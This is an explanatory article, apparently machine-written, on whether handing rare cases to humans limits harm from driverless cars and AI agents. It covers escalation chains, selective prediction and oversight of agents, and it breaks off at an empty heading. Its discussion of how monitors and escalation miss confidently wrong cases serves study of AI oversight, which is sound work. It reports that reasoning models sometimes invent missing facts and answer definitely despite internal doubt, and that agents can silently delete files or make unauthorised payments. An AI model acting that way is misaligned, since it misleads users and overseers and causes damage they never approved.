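# Does handing rare cases to humans limit the harm autonomous systems can do?

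## What does it mean for a machine to hand rare cases to a person?

Many automated systems handle ordinary cases alone and call a person when a case is unusual. Driverless taxis do this, and so do many AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks such as writing software. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent makes most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk situations and anything that needs judgment about context. Companies and regulators tend to regard the call to a person as a safety measure, hoping that a machine that calls for help at the right moments can act alone the rest of the time and still do little harm.

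Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a company post about its driverless taxis in US cities, describes a typical case. A car comes up to a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an odd pattern, which could mean that a lane shifts or closes. The car's software sends a worker in a distant office a question about which lane the cones close. Before answering, the worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. In harder cases the worker can propose a particular lane or a whole path for the car.

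The software keeps control of the car throughout. It can stop if that looks safest, or drive on without the worker's answer if the scene clears up, which Waymo says is how the vast majority of these situations end. If the car stays stuck, a roadside crew fetches it. Workers answer requests as they come in and don't watch particular cars beforehand. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers were on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

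### The long tail, and what happens to it

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a steady share of what a system encounters. Odd cones are one example. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep running into situations for which they have no prepared response.

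A system that learns from examples will have seen few rare cases, if any. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million purchased tickets. The sample will probably not include the grand prize, which matters more than any other outcome. A rare case can also consist entirely of familiar objects, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is leaning on it, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

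In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng complain that people use the phrase "long tail" loosely. They think the important facts are that dangerous events are rare and that a traffic scene has an enormous number of variables, and they consider the shape of the probability distribution irrelevant. They also prove a theorem about how rarity affects training. A neural network learns in small steps, and it estimates the direction of each step from a batch of examples. If *p* is the share of examples that are critical for safety, and rarity is defined as *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, then the estimate from the whole batch has at least 10^*r* times the variance of an estimate that leaves out the contributions of the ordinary examples. If one example in a million is critical, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger. The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute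 nothing on average and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng expect both assumptions to hold only approximately. They also point out that a safer car meets fewer dangerous events and so has less to learn from.

Escalation means passing a case, or a question about it, from an automated system to a person. An alternative is to collect rare situations as they turn up and train the system on each one. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* argues that this cannot work where most of the value lies in the tail, because fixing problems as they come up never reaches most of it. This makes escalation attractive, since nobody has to foresee the situation.

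Escalation depends on more than the competence of the person who answers. It also needs a trigger that makes the system call, a connection, and staff with the time and authority to act. Together these make up the escalation channel. For a driverless car, the trigger is in the software and the connection is wireless. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) considers how escalation could fail during a power cut. The cut could take down all wireless communication, so that no advice reached the cars. Even if the connection survived, the cars' software might reject everything the staff proposed.

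Companies plan for cases where no person answers a vehicle's request for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request gets no reply would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to the senator that the average wait for an answer is a matter of seconds and that the car pulls over if it cannot keep a stable connection. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the stable stopped state that a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey's office raises the concern that this plan assumes the vehicle can reach that state without guidance.

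A missed case is one that the system gets wrong without escalating it to a person. Koopman mentions training data that contained no people in yellow raincoats, so the software took anything yellow for a road sign. A car with that fault would not ask a remote worker about a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes a different failure in Austin in January 2026, when a car beside a stopped school bus did send a question but got a wrong answer.

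### Four arrangements

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that have little in common. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is a gate. If the system goes ahead anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed the outcome, the person is a switch. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine.

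The NTSB, following the engineering body SAE International, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives to a vehicle in driverless operation. The software selects which cases to send to this worker, who knows nothing about the others. By Baum and Laux's test, the worker is a gate only when the car will not proceed without an answer. In many cases, the software resolves the problem while waiting for an answer, so the worker has no effect on the outcome.

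A coding agent can instead have a person approve every action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person who answers these prompts is a gate, and the system doesn't need to recognise rare cases, because the ordinary ones go to that person too. New sessions now generally start with an automated check in place of most prompts, a change that began with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

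A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle while it drives itself and takes over at a sign of trouble. The driver and the machine both monitor for trouble, and engineers call it a disengagement when either switches off the self-driving mode. Baum and Laux illustrate the limit of human monitoring with emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. A person can only adjust the settings beforehand.

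Some systems hand over control entirely. An airliner's autopilot may disconnect when the airspeed readings it relies on no longer match. A warning sounds, and from then on the pilots fly by hand. Unlike a remote worker, who only answers a question about the task, the pilots take over the whole task, and they do so just when the autopilot can't handle the situation. Waymo's cars are classed as SAE Level 4, which means they are supposed to manage their own failures and stop safely without a driver ready to take over.

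Real systems mix the four. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless somebody overrides it. People also disagree about where advice ends and control begins. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks one could argue that a Waymo car drops to SAE Level 2, where a human must supervise the driving, for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote workers can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is more than advice.

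*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a further position "over the loop". People in this position set a system's objectives and review its overall performance, but the system does not escalate individual cases to them.

### The escalation argument

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes human involvement as "frequently invoked as a safeguard". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, who doubt that today's agents support it properly, trace the recommendation to an intuition that meaningful oversight can keep the risks of automation manageable. Applied to rare cases, the intuition becomes an argument with several premises:

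1. The system does well in ordinary cases and is weak in rare ones.
2. It recognises the rare cases when it meets them.
3. It hands them to a person.
4. The person handles them well.
5. So the harm stays small.

This is the escalation argument, and each of its premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A system may recognise most rare cases but overlook some, and the missed cases are those it overlooks and gets wrong. Handing a case over covers the whole channel to the person, so a request that sits in a queue until it is too late has not been handed over. Koopman says that to handle a case well, a remote worker must understand the situation, which may include what happened before the request, and have enough time and control over the vehicle to act.

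The conclusion that "the harm stays small" can mean two things. The weak conclusion is that escalation lowers average harm, so that over many cases a system that calls people does less damage than it would alone. The strong conclusion is that escalation prevents any single case from ending in a loss above some limit.

An invented example shows how different the two conclusions are. A system meets 1,000 unusual cases a year and, left alone, gets every one wrong. The mistake costs $1,000 in 999 of them and $10 million in the other, for a yearly loss of about $11 million. If an escalation channel catches any given case 99 times in 100 and sends it to people who never err, the average yearly loss falls by 99%, to about $110,000, and the weak conclusion holds. The worst single loss is still $10 million, but it happens about once in a hundred years instead of every year. To keep the worst loss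 below that, the system would have to catch the $10 million case every time, and we can't tell whether it does from a catch rate averaged over all 1,000 cases.

The same gap between the average and the extreme appears in *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on why self-driving cars had fallen so far behind other uses of deep learning. Its main answer is that the field's benchmarks measure average-case performance, while driving demands more than a good average. Someone who runs a fleet of delivery robots may care mostly about the weak conclusion, but someone who fears a catastrophe needs the strong one.

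### The incompetence argument

People also draw comfort from a machine's calls for help in another way, and it is easy to slide from one line of thought to the other. On this view the calls are reassuring because they reveal how limited the machine is:

1. Doing great damage takes competence in many unfamiliar situations, because plans go wrong and people resist.
2. A system that still needs help in rare cases lacks that competence.
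3. So it cannot do great damage.

This is the incompetence argument, in which safety is supposed to follow from what the machine cannot do. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, disputes a similar argument, that a general AI would be bad at taking over the planet because nobody had intended it for that.

If the connection to the remote workers is cut, the escalation argument fails because no case reaches a person, but the incompetence argument still holds because the system is no more capable than before. The incompetence argument doesn't depend on remote workers, their training or their response times, so it would apply equally to a machine that got stuck in rare cases and called nobody.

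The two arguments also cover different harms. Mitchell and colleagues list silently deleted files and unauthorised payments among the things an agent can do, and a system can do either by mistake. The incompetence argument doesn't apply to damage of that sort, however large. It applies to damage that takes a long run of successful steps against obstacles, such as seizing control of something that people are defending. Its conclusion is that such damage has an upper limit, whatever the average. So it can seem to supply what is missing for someone who accepts the weak conclusion of the escalation argument and wants the strong one.

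The escalation and incompetence arguments are harder to combine than they seem. In the escalation argument, a person makes up for what the system cannot do, but the incompetence argument holds only if that shortfall remains. An agent that gets a good answer every time it is stuck can continue past the point where its own ability runs out.

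## What must hold for escalation to limit harm?

A system that calls people for help can still do harm in three ways. It can miss a hard case. It can escalate the case and get an answer that is wrong or comes too late. It can also do damage while it waits. The expected harm is the sum of the three, each weighted by its severity:

*H* = *n*(1 − *r*)*A* + *nr*(1 − *j*)*B* + *kwC*

- *H* is the expected harm over some period or number of actions.
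- *n* is the number of hard cases, meaning those the system would get wrong without help.
- *r* is the share of hard cases that it recognises and escalates.
- *j* is the share of escalated hard cases in which the person's answer is right and takes effect in time.
- *k* is the number of all requests for help, including needless ones.
- *w* is the share of requests in which the wait does damage.
- *A*, *B* and *C* are average losses: *A* for a missed case, *B* for an escalated case that goes wrong anyway, and *C* for a damaging wait.

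The formula assumes that the system handles ordinary cases correctly. It also leaves out the chance that the system escalates an ordinary case needlessly and a person then gets it wrong.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a similar formula, multiplying the probability that a system fails by the probability that a failure leads to harm and by the average severity of that harm. Escalation lowers the probability that a failure leads to harm. But they assume that harm occurs only when a system carries out a faulty output, which excludes cases such as a car that correctly stops to ask for help and blocks a fire engine. The formula here therefore includes a separate term for waiting.

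### The conditions, in order

To keep *H* low, five things have to go right:

1. The system recognises the case.
2. It can pause safely.
3. It reaches someone.
4. That person judges correctly and in time.
5. The harm can still be prevented or undone.

The system must first recognize that a case needs a human, because the later conditions in the list cannot help with a case that nobody hears about. Koopman calls this far from a solved problem, since machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

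A safe pause keeps *w* and *C* small. A coding agent can usually stop between two edits without causing harm, but a car can't safely stop in a freeway lane. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires every escalation to be tied to the state it paused. Otherwise a reviewer might rule on a situation the agent has already left.

The last three conditions are all part of *j*. A correct answer doesn't help if it reaches the system too late, or if it concerns a payment nobody can reverse.

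Small weaknesses compound along such a chain. If each condition holds in 95% of the hard cases that get that far, all five hold in 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Almost a quarter of the hard cases would still go wrong, even though each part of the channel looks reliable. Srivastava and Sah use a stricter measure. They score a system from 0 to 1 on each of three things: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly failures come to light. The worst score becomes the system's level of automation, so a good override button doesn't improve the result if people discover failures too late to use it.

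Chemical plants use a comparable arrangement, in which an instrument sets off an alarm and an operator responds. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to respond as one safeguard. A plant that claims this safeguard cuts risk by more than a factor of 10 must treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which has its own engineering standard.

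An alarm must also be specific, auditable, independent and dependable before engineers count it as a separate layer of protection, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*. Independence is difficult for escalation because the trigger is usually part of the same software that is about to make the mistake.

### A million actions

Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are hard and would go wrong without help. It recognises and escalates 90% of the hard ones, and people judge 95% of those correctly. Suppose also that every request reaches someone in time and that waiting does no damage.

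The system escalates 900 cases and misses 100. Reviewers get 855 of the 900 right and 45 wrong. Harmful outcomes therefore fall from 1,000 to 145, or by a factor of about 7, which would put this channel in HSE's lower class. Even perfect reviewers would leave 100 harmful outcomes, because the system never escalated those cases.

| Recognised | Judged correctly | Missed | Misjudged | Total harmful |
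|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| 90% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% | 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Raising recognition from 90% to 95% prevents slightly more harm here than making the reviewers infallible. A company that puts all its effort into training reviewers will soon reach a limit, because reviewers can't prevent harm in cases that are never escalated to them.

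The example leaves out false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 needless flags per million harmless actions. With 999,000 ordinary actions, that rate would add 9,990 requests to the 900 real ones, so about one request in 12 would involve a hard case. Reviewers might well become less careful. If their accuracy dropped from 95% to 80%, the total would rise from 145 to 280.

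Whether engineers can eliminate the 100 missed cases by fixing each one after it happens depends on how many different kinds there are. In a talk for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds. A billion miles of testing would turn up each kind about 10 times, so engineers would have a good chance of fixing them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds. The same testing would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing them would lengthen the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

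### When a few losses carry most of the total

So far we have treated every harmful outcome as equally bad. In many fields, though, losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for most of the total loss. This differs from the long tail, which describes how rare cases are rather than how much harm they do. According to *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), catastrophic risk modelling focuses on heavy-tailed losses.

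Nuclear power is a well-documented example. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and puts a dollar value on the damage from each. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage. A safeguard that prevented the other 173 accidents but missed Fukushima would have stopped more than 99% of the accidents and left most of the damage.

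Wheatley and colleagues fit a Pareto distribution to nuclear accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million. In this distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*x*/*u*)^−α, where *u* is the $20 million threshold and a smaller α makes very large losses more likely. They estimate α at about 0.55, so losses above any given size are only about 3.5 times as common as losses above ten times that size. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless there is a limit on how large a loss can be. The expected yearly damage therefore depends on a limit that nobody has observed. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that damage at about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and at about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly.

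If the losses from the 1,000 hard cases followed the same curve, the largest loss would typically make up around 45% of the total. The system would have a 10% chance of missing that case, assuming it recognises severe cases as reliably as mild ones. But it may recognise severe cases less reliably. If the most damaging situations are also the strangest, *A*, the average loss over missed cases, will be higher than the average over all hard cases.

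The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to better operator training and new emergency procedures. Wheatley and colleagues also found that, among accidents above the $20 million threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became heavier. They mention a known pattern in complex engineering, in which better control suppresses small accidents but makes extreme ones more frequent or larger. Only 103 accidents were above the threshold, too few to establish that pattern here, and Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that operators may simply have begun to report more of the smaller ones. The finding that a few accidents cause most of the damage is much more secure.

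Nobody has comparable data for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring them, says that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control extreme risks.

Heavy tails also weaken the evidence from testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives the standard formula for how many random trials a tester needs:

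*N* ≥ *a*² log(1/δ) / 2ε²

Here *N* is the number of trials, *a* is the largest possible loss, ε is the error the tester will accept in the estimated average, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% sure that the true average loss is no more than $10 above the measured one. If the largest possible loss in a trial is $1,000, about 15,000 trials are enough. If it is $10 million, the formula requires about 1.5 trillion. The formula can't give a number if the largest possible loss is unknown.

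### When every copy misses the same case

The arithmetic above uses averages, which are the same whether failures are independent or come all at once. Suppose the 1,000 hard cases fall to 1,000 copies of one system. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of missing its case, the number of misses will almost always be between 70 and 130. If all the copies face the same situation and react identically, there is a 90% chance of no misses and a 10% chance of 1,000 misses at once. The average is 100 misses either way.

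Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) that it can be a major cause of breakdown in systems with many backups. Its examples include contaminated fuel that disables all of a plant's emergency generators and a design defect shared by identical components. Similarly, all the machines in a fleet that runs on one piece of software share that software's defects.

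A common measure is the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines as the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events that take out the whole group. Even a small beta can greatly raise the chance that every backup fails at once. If ten backups each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10²⁰. If 1% of their failures have a common cause, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

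Waymo's cars have missed the same kind of case several times in one day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo describes five events on April 19, 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix without recognising them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. Waymo updated the software in June and made more remote assistance available to cars that had already entered a construction zone. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after cars entered closed freeway lanes.

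A shared cause can also overwhelm the people who answer the requests. Koopman asks companies to plan for a surge of requests during an event such as a power cut. At Waymo's staffing in February 2026, if a tenth of the fleet called at once, about 70 workers would face 300 requests. *j* would fall, and the damage from waiting would rise.

Having a different AI model check each action weakens the correlation less than one would expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts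 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

Copies of the same model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.68. Ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones. The market was no more accurate than one copy working alone.

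### What would have to be bounded

The strong conclusion of the escalation argument requires a limit on the loss that one cause can produce before something stops it. The largest such loss is *m* × *s*, where *m* is the number of copies that can fail together and *s* is the most damage one copy can do in that time. Neither *r* nor *j* appears in this product, so escalation alone could provide the limit only if the system caught every case capable of exceeding the limit and people handled all of those cases correctly.

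A more practical approach is to restrict what the system can do without a person, whether or not it rates the case as difficult. A payment agent might need approval for any transfer above $1,000. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) partly follows this approach, with four levels of severity adapted from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing and goes to a person at once, a critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result, and people see only a sample of failures at the third level. But the levels apply only to failures that monitoring has detected, so a missed failure is never assigned one.

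A limit on each action must also come with a limit on the total. An agent that can send $1,000 without approval can lose $10 million in 10,000 payments, and 100 copies with the same fault can lose $1 billion. If people can approve transfers of any size, there is also no limit on the loss from a mistaken approval.

Insurers face the same problem when they estimate the most they could have to pay. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) recommends a standard calculation of the probable maximum loss when many claims arrive together, but notes that no historical data on AI catastrophes exist to calibrate it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of a model on which many insured companies depend. They would all suffer losses at once, and the maximum loss has no fixed bound because the number of such companies keeps growing. An insurer can still cap its liability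 by contract, but Wheatley and colleagues observe that in the nuclear industry, governments and society bear all losses above the cap.

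## Can a system tell when it is out of its depth?

The worked example of a million actions assumed that the system recognised 90% of its hard cases. To do that, a system needs some measure of how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers have worked on such measures since the 1950s, mostly under the name "selective prediction", in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. A person can then handle the cases it abstains on.

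### A predictor, a score and a threshold

A selective system has a predictor *f*, which turns an input *x*, such as a photograph, into an answer. A confidence score κ(*x*) ranks inputs by how likely the answer is to be right. The system gives its answer if the score reaches a threshold θ and abstains otherwise.

The simplest confidence score for a neural network requires no extra computation. The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer, and the numbers add up to 1. The classifier selects the answer with the largest number, and that number also serves as the confidence score, which engineers call the softmax response. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats variation between the runs as a sign of doubt.

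Two quantities describe the result:

φ = E[*g*(*x*)]

*R* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) *g*(*x*)] / φ

- φ is the coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself.
- *R* is the selective risk, the error rate on those cases.
- *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains.
- *y* is the correct answer, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.
- E is the average over all cases.

A system that answers 800 cases out of 1,000 and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, and a lower curve means a better system.

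Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to modern neural networks. One of their classifiers sorted small pictures into ten classes and got about 6.5% wrong when it had to classify every picture. They used about 5,000 pictures to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to test it.

| Target error | Coverage | Measured error | Share of mistakes escalated |
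|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 89% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 64% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and corresponds to *r*, the recognised share in the harm formula. At the strictest setting, *r* comes close to the 90% assumed earlier, but the classifier abstains on 21% of the pictures, and it would have been right about nearly three-quarters of those. At that rate, a system handling a million cases would send about 214,000 of them to people.

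The choice of score also matters. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at 60% coverage the softmax response left an error rate of 10%, while Monte Carlo dropout left more than 20%.

### What an abstention is worth

Under Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, a system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the loss from abstaining, the condition is *pL* > *c*, so the threshold for *p* is *c*/*L*.

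Suppose an agent pays invoices. A wrong payment costs $200, and asking a clerk costs $5 in working time. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $2, so the agent should pay without asking. If it is 10%, the expected loss is $20, so the agent should ask.

If a wrong payment costs $1 million, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 200,000. The rule gets harder to apply as mistakes become more expensive, because few systems can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a million, and nobody could check that they do without a huge number of examples.

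Liang, Peng and Sun point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) that the rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, which are hard to obtain. Softmax responses add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they often don't match how frequently the model is right. Scores that do match are called calibrated, meaning that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. A risk–coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on whether they are calibrated. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that recent methods for improving calibration can make selective classification worse.

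### Guarantees and what they assume

Geifman and El-Yaniv avoided costs altogether, because hardly anyone can put a price on switching off an autopilot at the wrong moment. In their method the user names an acceptable error rate *r*\* and a small probability δ, and the algorithm looks for a threshold that satisfies

Pr(*R* > *r*\*) < δ

The algorithm sorts a set of labelled calibration examples by confidence. It tries a threshold, counts the mistakes above it and calculates the highest true error rate consistent with that count. Then it moves the threshold up or down and repeats. On ImageNet, the algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with probability 99.9%, while the model answered almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses.

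The bound is simplest when the system makes no mistakes on *m* accepted examples. For a threshold fixed in advance, the upper bound *b* on the error rate then solves (1 − *b*)^*m* = δ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.001, *b* is about 0.7%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in a million at the same δ would require about 6.9 million accepted examples without a mistake.

Conformal methods offer a related guarantee. They use calibration data to score how badly the model's output fits each correct answer, and set a cut-off that, say, 95% of the scores stay below, with a small correction for sample size. For a new case, the method returns every answer whose score is within the cut-off, and this set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 95%. If the set has several members, the system can call a person.

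The 95% is an average over all cases. A conformal method could fail on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the cases and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Under either assumption, new cases have to resemble the calibration data, and a rare case may not.

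Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a case can differ from the training data. In a label shift, the right answer is not on the model's list, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs sees a fox, so any answer it gives is wrong. In a covariate shift, the right answer is on the list but the inputs have changed, perhaps because of fog or a new camera. They propose a confidence score based on the gap between the network's top raw outputs, before scaling makes them add up to 1, and find it more reliable than the usual scores under moderate shifts of both kinds. But their framework assumes that an earlier step has removed outliers, inputs that follow no statistical pattern, and removing them is a large part of the problem of deciding which cases to hand to humans.

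### A hundred confident mistakes

In an invented example, a system receives 100,000 cases, of which 99,900 resemble its training data and 100 are of a new kind. It gets 5% of the familiar cases wrong, mostly with low confidence, and all 100 new cases wrong, mostly with very high confidence.

| Threshold | Familiar cases answered | Familiar mistakes | Novel mistakes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
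| None | 99,900 | 4,995 | 100 | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | 79,920 | 799 | 95 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 49,950 | 50 | 90 | 0.28% |

The strictest threshold cuts selective risk, the usual measure, by a factor of 18. But the system still answers 90 of the 100 novel cases, and errors on these now make up 64% of its mistakes instead of 2%. If novel cases get confidence scores as high as the surest familiar ones, only a threshold that escalates every case will catch them. Koopman's pedestrian in a yellow raincoat, whom the software mistakes for a road sign, could be such a case.

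Calibration data probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If a certain kind of case turns up once in 100,000, a calibration set of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of containing even one example.

Experiments confirm that confidence scores become less reliable on unfamiliar data, although how much depends on the kind of change. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested classifiers on a mix of ordinary and deliberately corrupted pictures, and penalised them for every corrupted picture they failed to reject. Noise made the task harder than any other kind of corruption, whichever confidence score was used.

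Engineers have two partial remedies. One is to add a second signal to confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a measure of how far an input lies from familiar ones in the network's internal representation. The other is to monitor how often the system abstains. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound on coverage, the share of inputs on which the system doesn't abstain. The bound holds with high probability as long as the data distribution stays the same, so a breach suggests that the distribution has changed. This could show that a whole fleet has driven into a snowstorm, but it needs a batch of inputs and so wouldn't detect a single strange pedestrian.

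### Who gains from the abstentions

A system can be confidently wrong even about kinds of cases it has seen before. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually appears with the right answer. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around a lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may have gone unnoticed.

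Jones and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and raised the confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. They then looked at the group on which each classifier had done worst to begin with:

- In a text task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
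- In the X-rays and two other datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- In a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. Within that group, the more confident the classifier was, the more often it was wrong.

The worst-performing groups had disproportionately many confident mistakes. Switching to a training method that evens out accuracy between groups largely fixed this, and abstention then helped every group. But that method requires group labels during training, and people can't label rare situations they haven't thought of.

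### Questions that have no answer

These experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of answers. A language model can produce any text, including "I don't know", so it may not need a separate threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that something like a threshold operates anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. The same mechanism would explain why a model answers when it should abstain, if it is highly confident in a wrong answer.

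*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog without mentioning its weight, which the dose depends on. The researchers also made standard mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. A smaller language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

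Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions about famous unknowns to almost none on a set of medical questions. Model size made hardly any difference, with Meta's Llama models abstaining about as well at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion.

Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of steps before answering, often by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the versions without this training, and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, it got more answerable questions right but did not abstain more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes abstained less. They suspect that rewarding definite answers teaches a model to give them.

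The models' reasoning often showed that information was missing. It expressed more doubt than their final answers, but the models still gave definite answers, in some cases after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. If that is right, recognizing an unsolvable problem is less of an obstacle than getting the model to act on that recognition. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention without many more needless refusals. However, all this concerns two fairly small open models from a generation that is now old. Results for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, were mixed.

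### Frontier models in 2026

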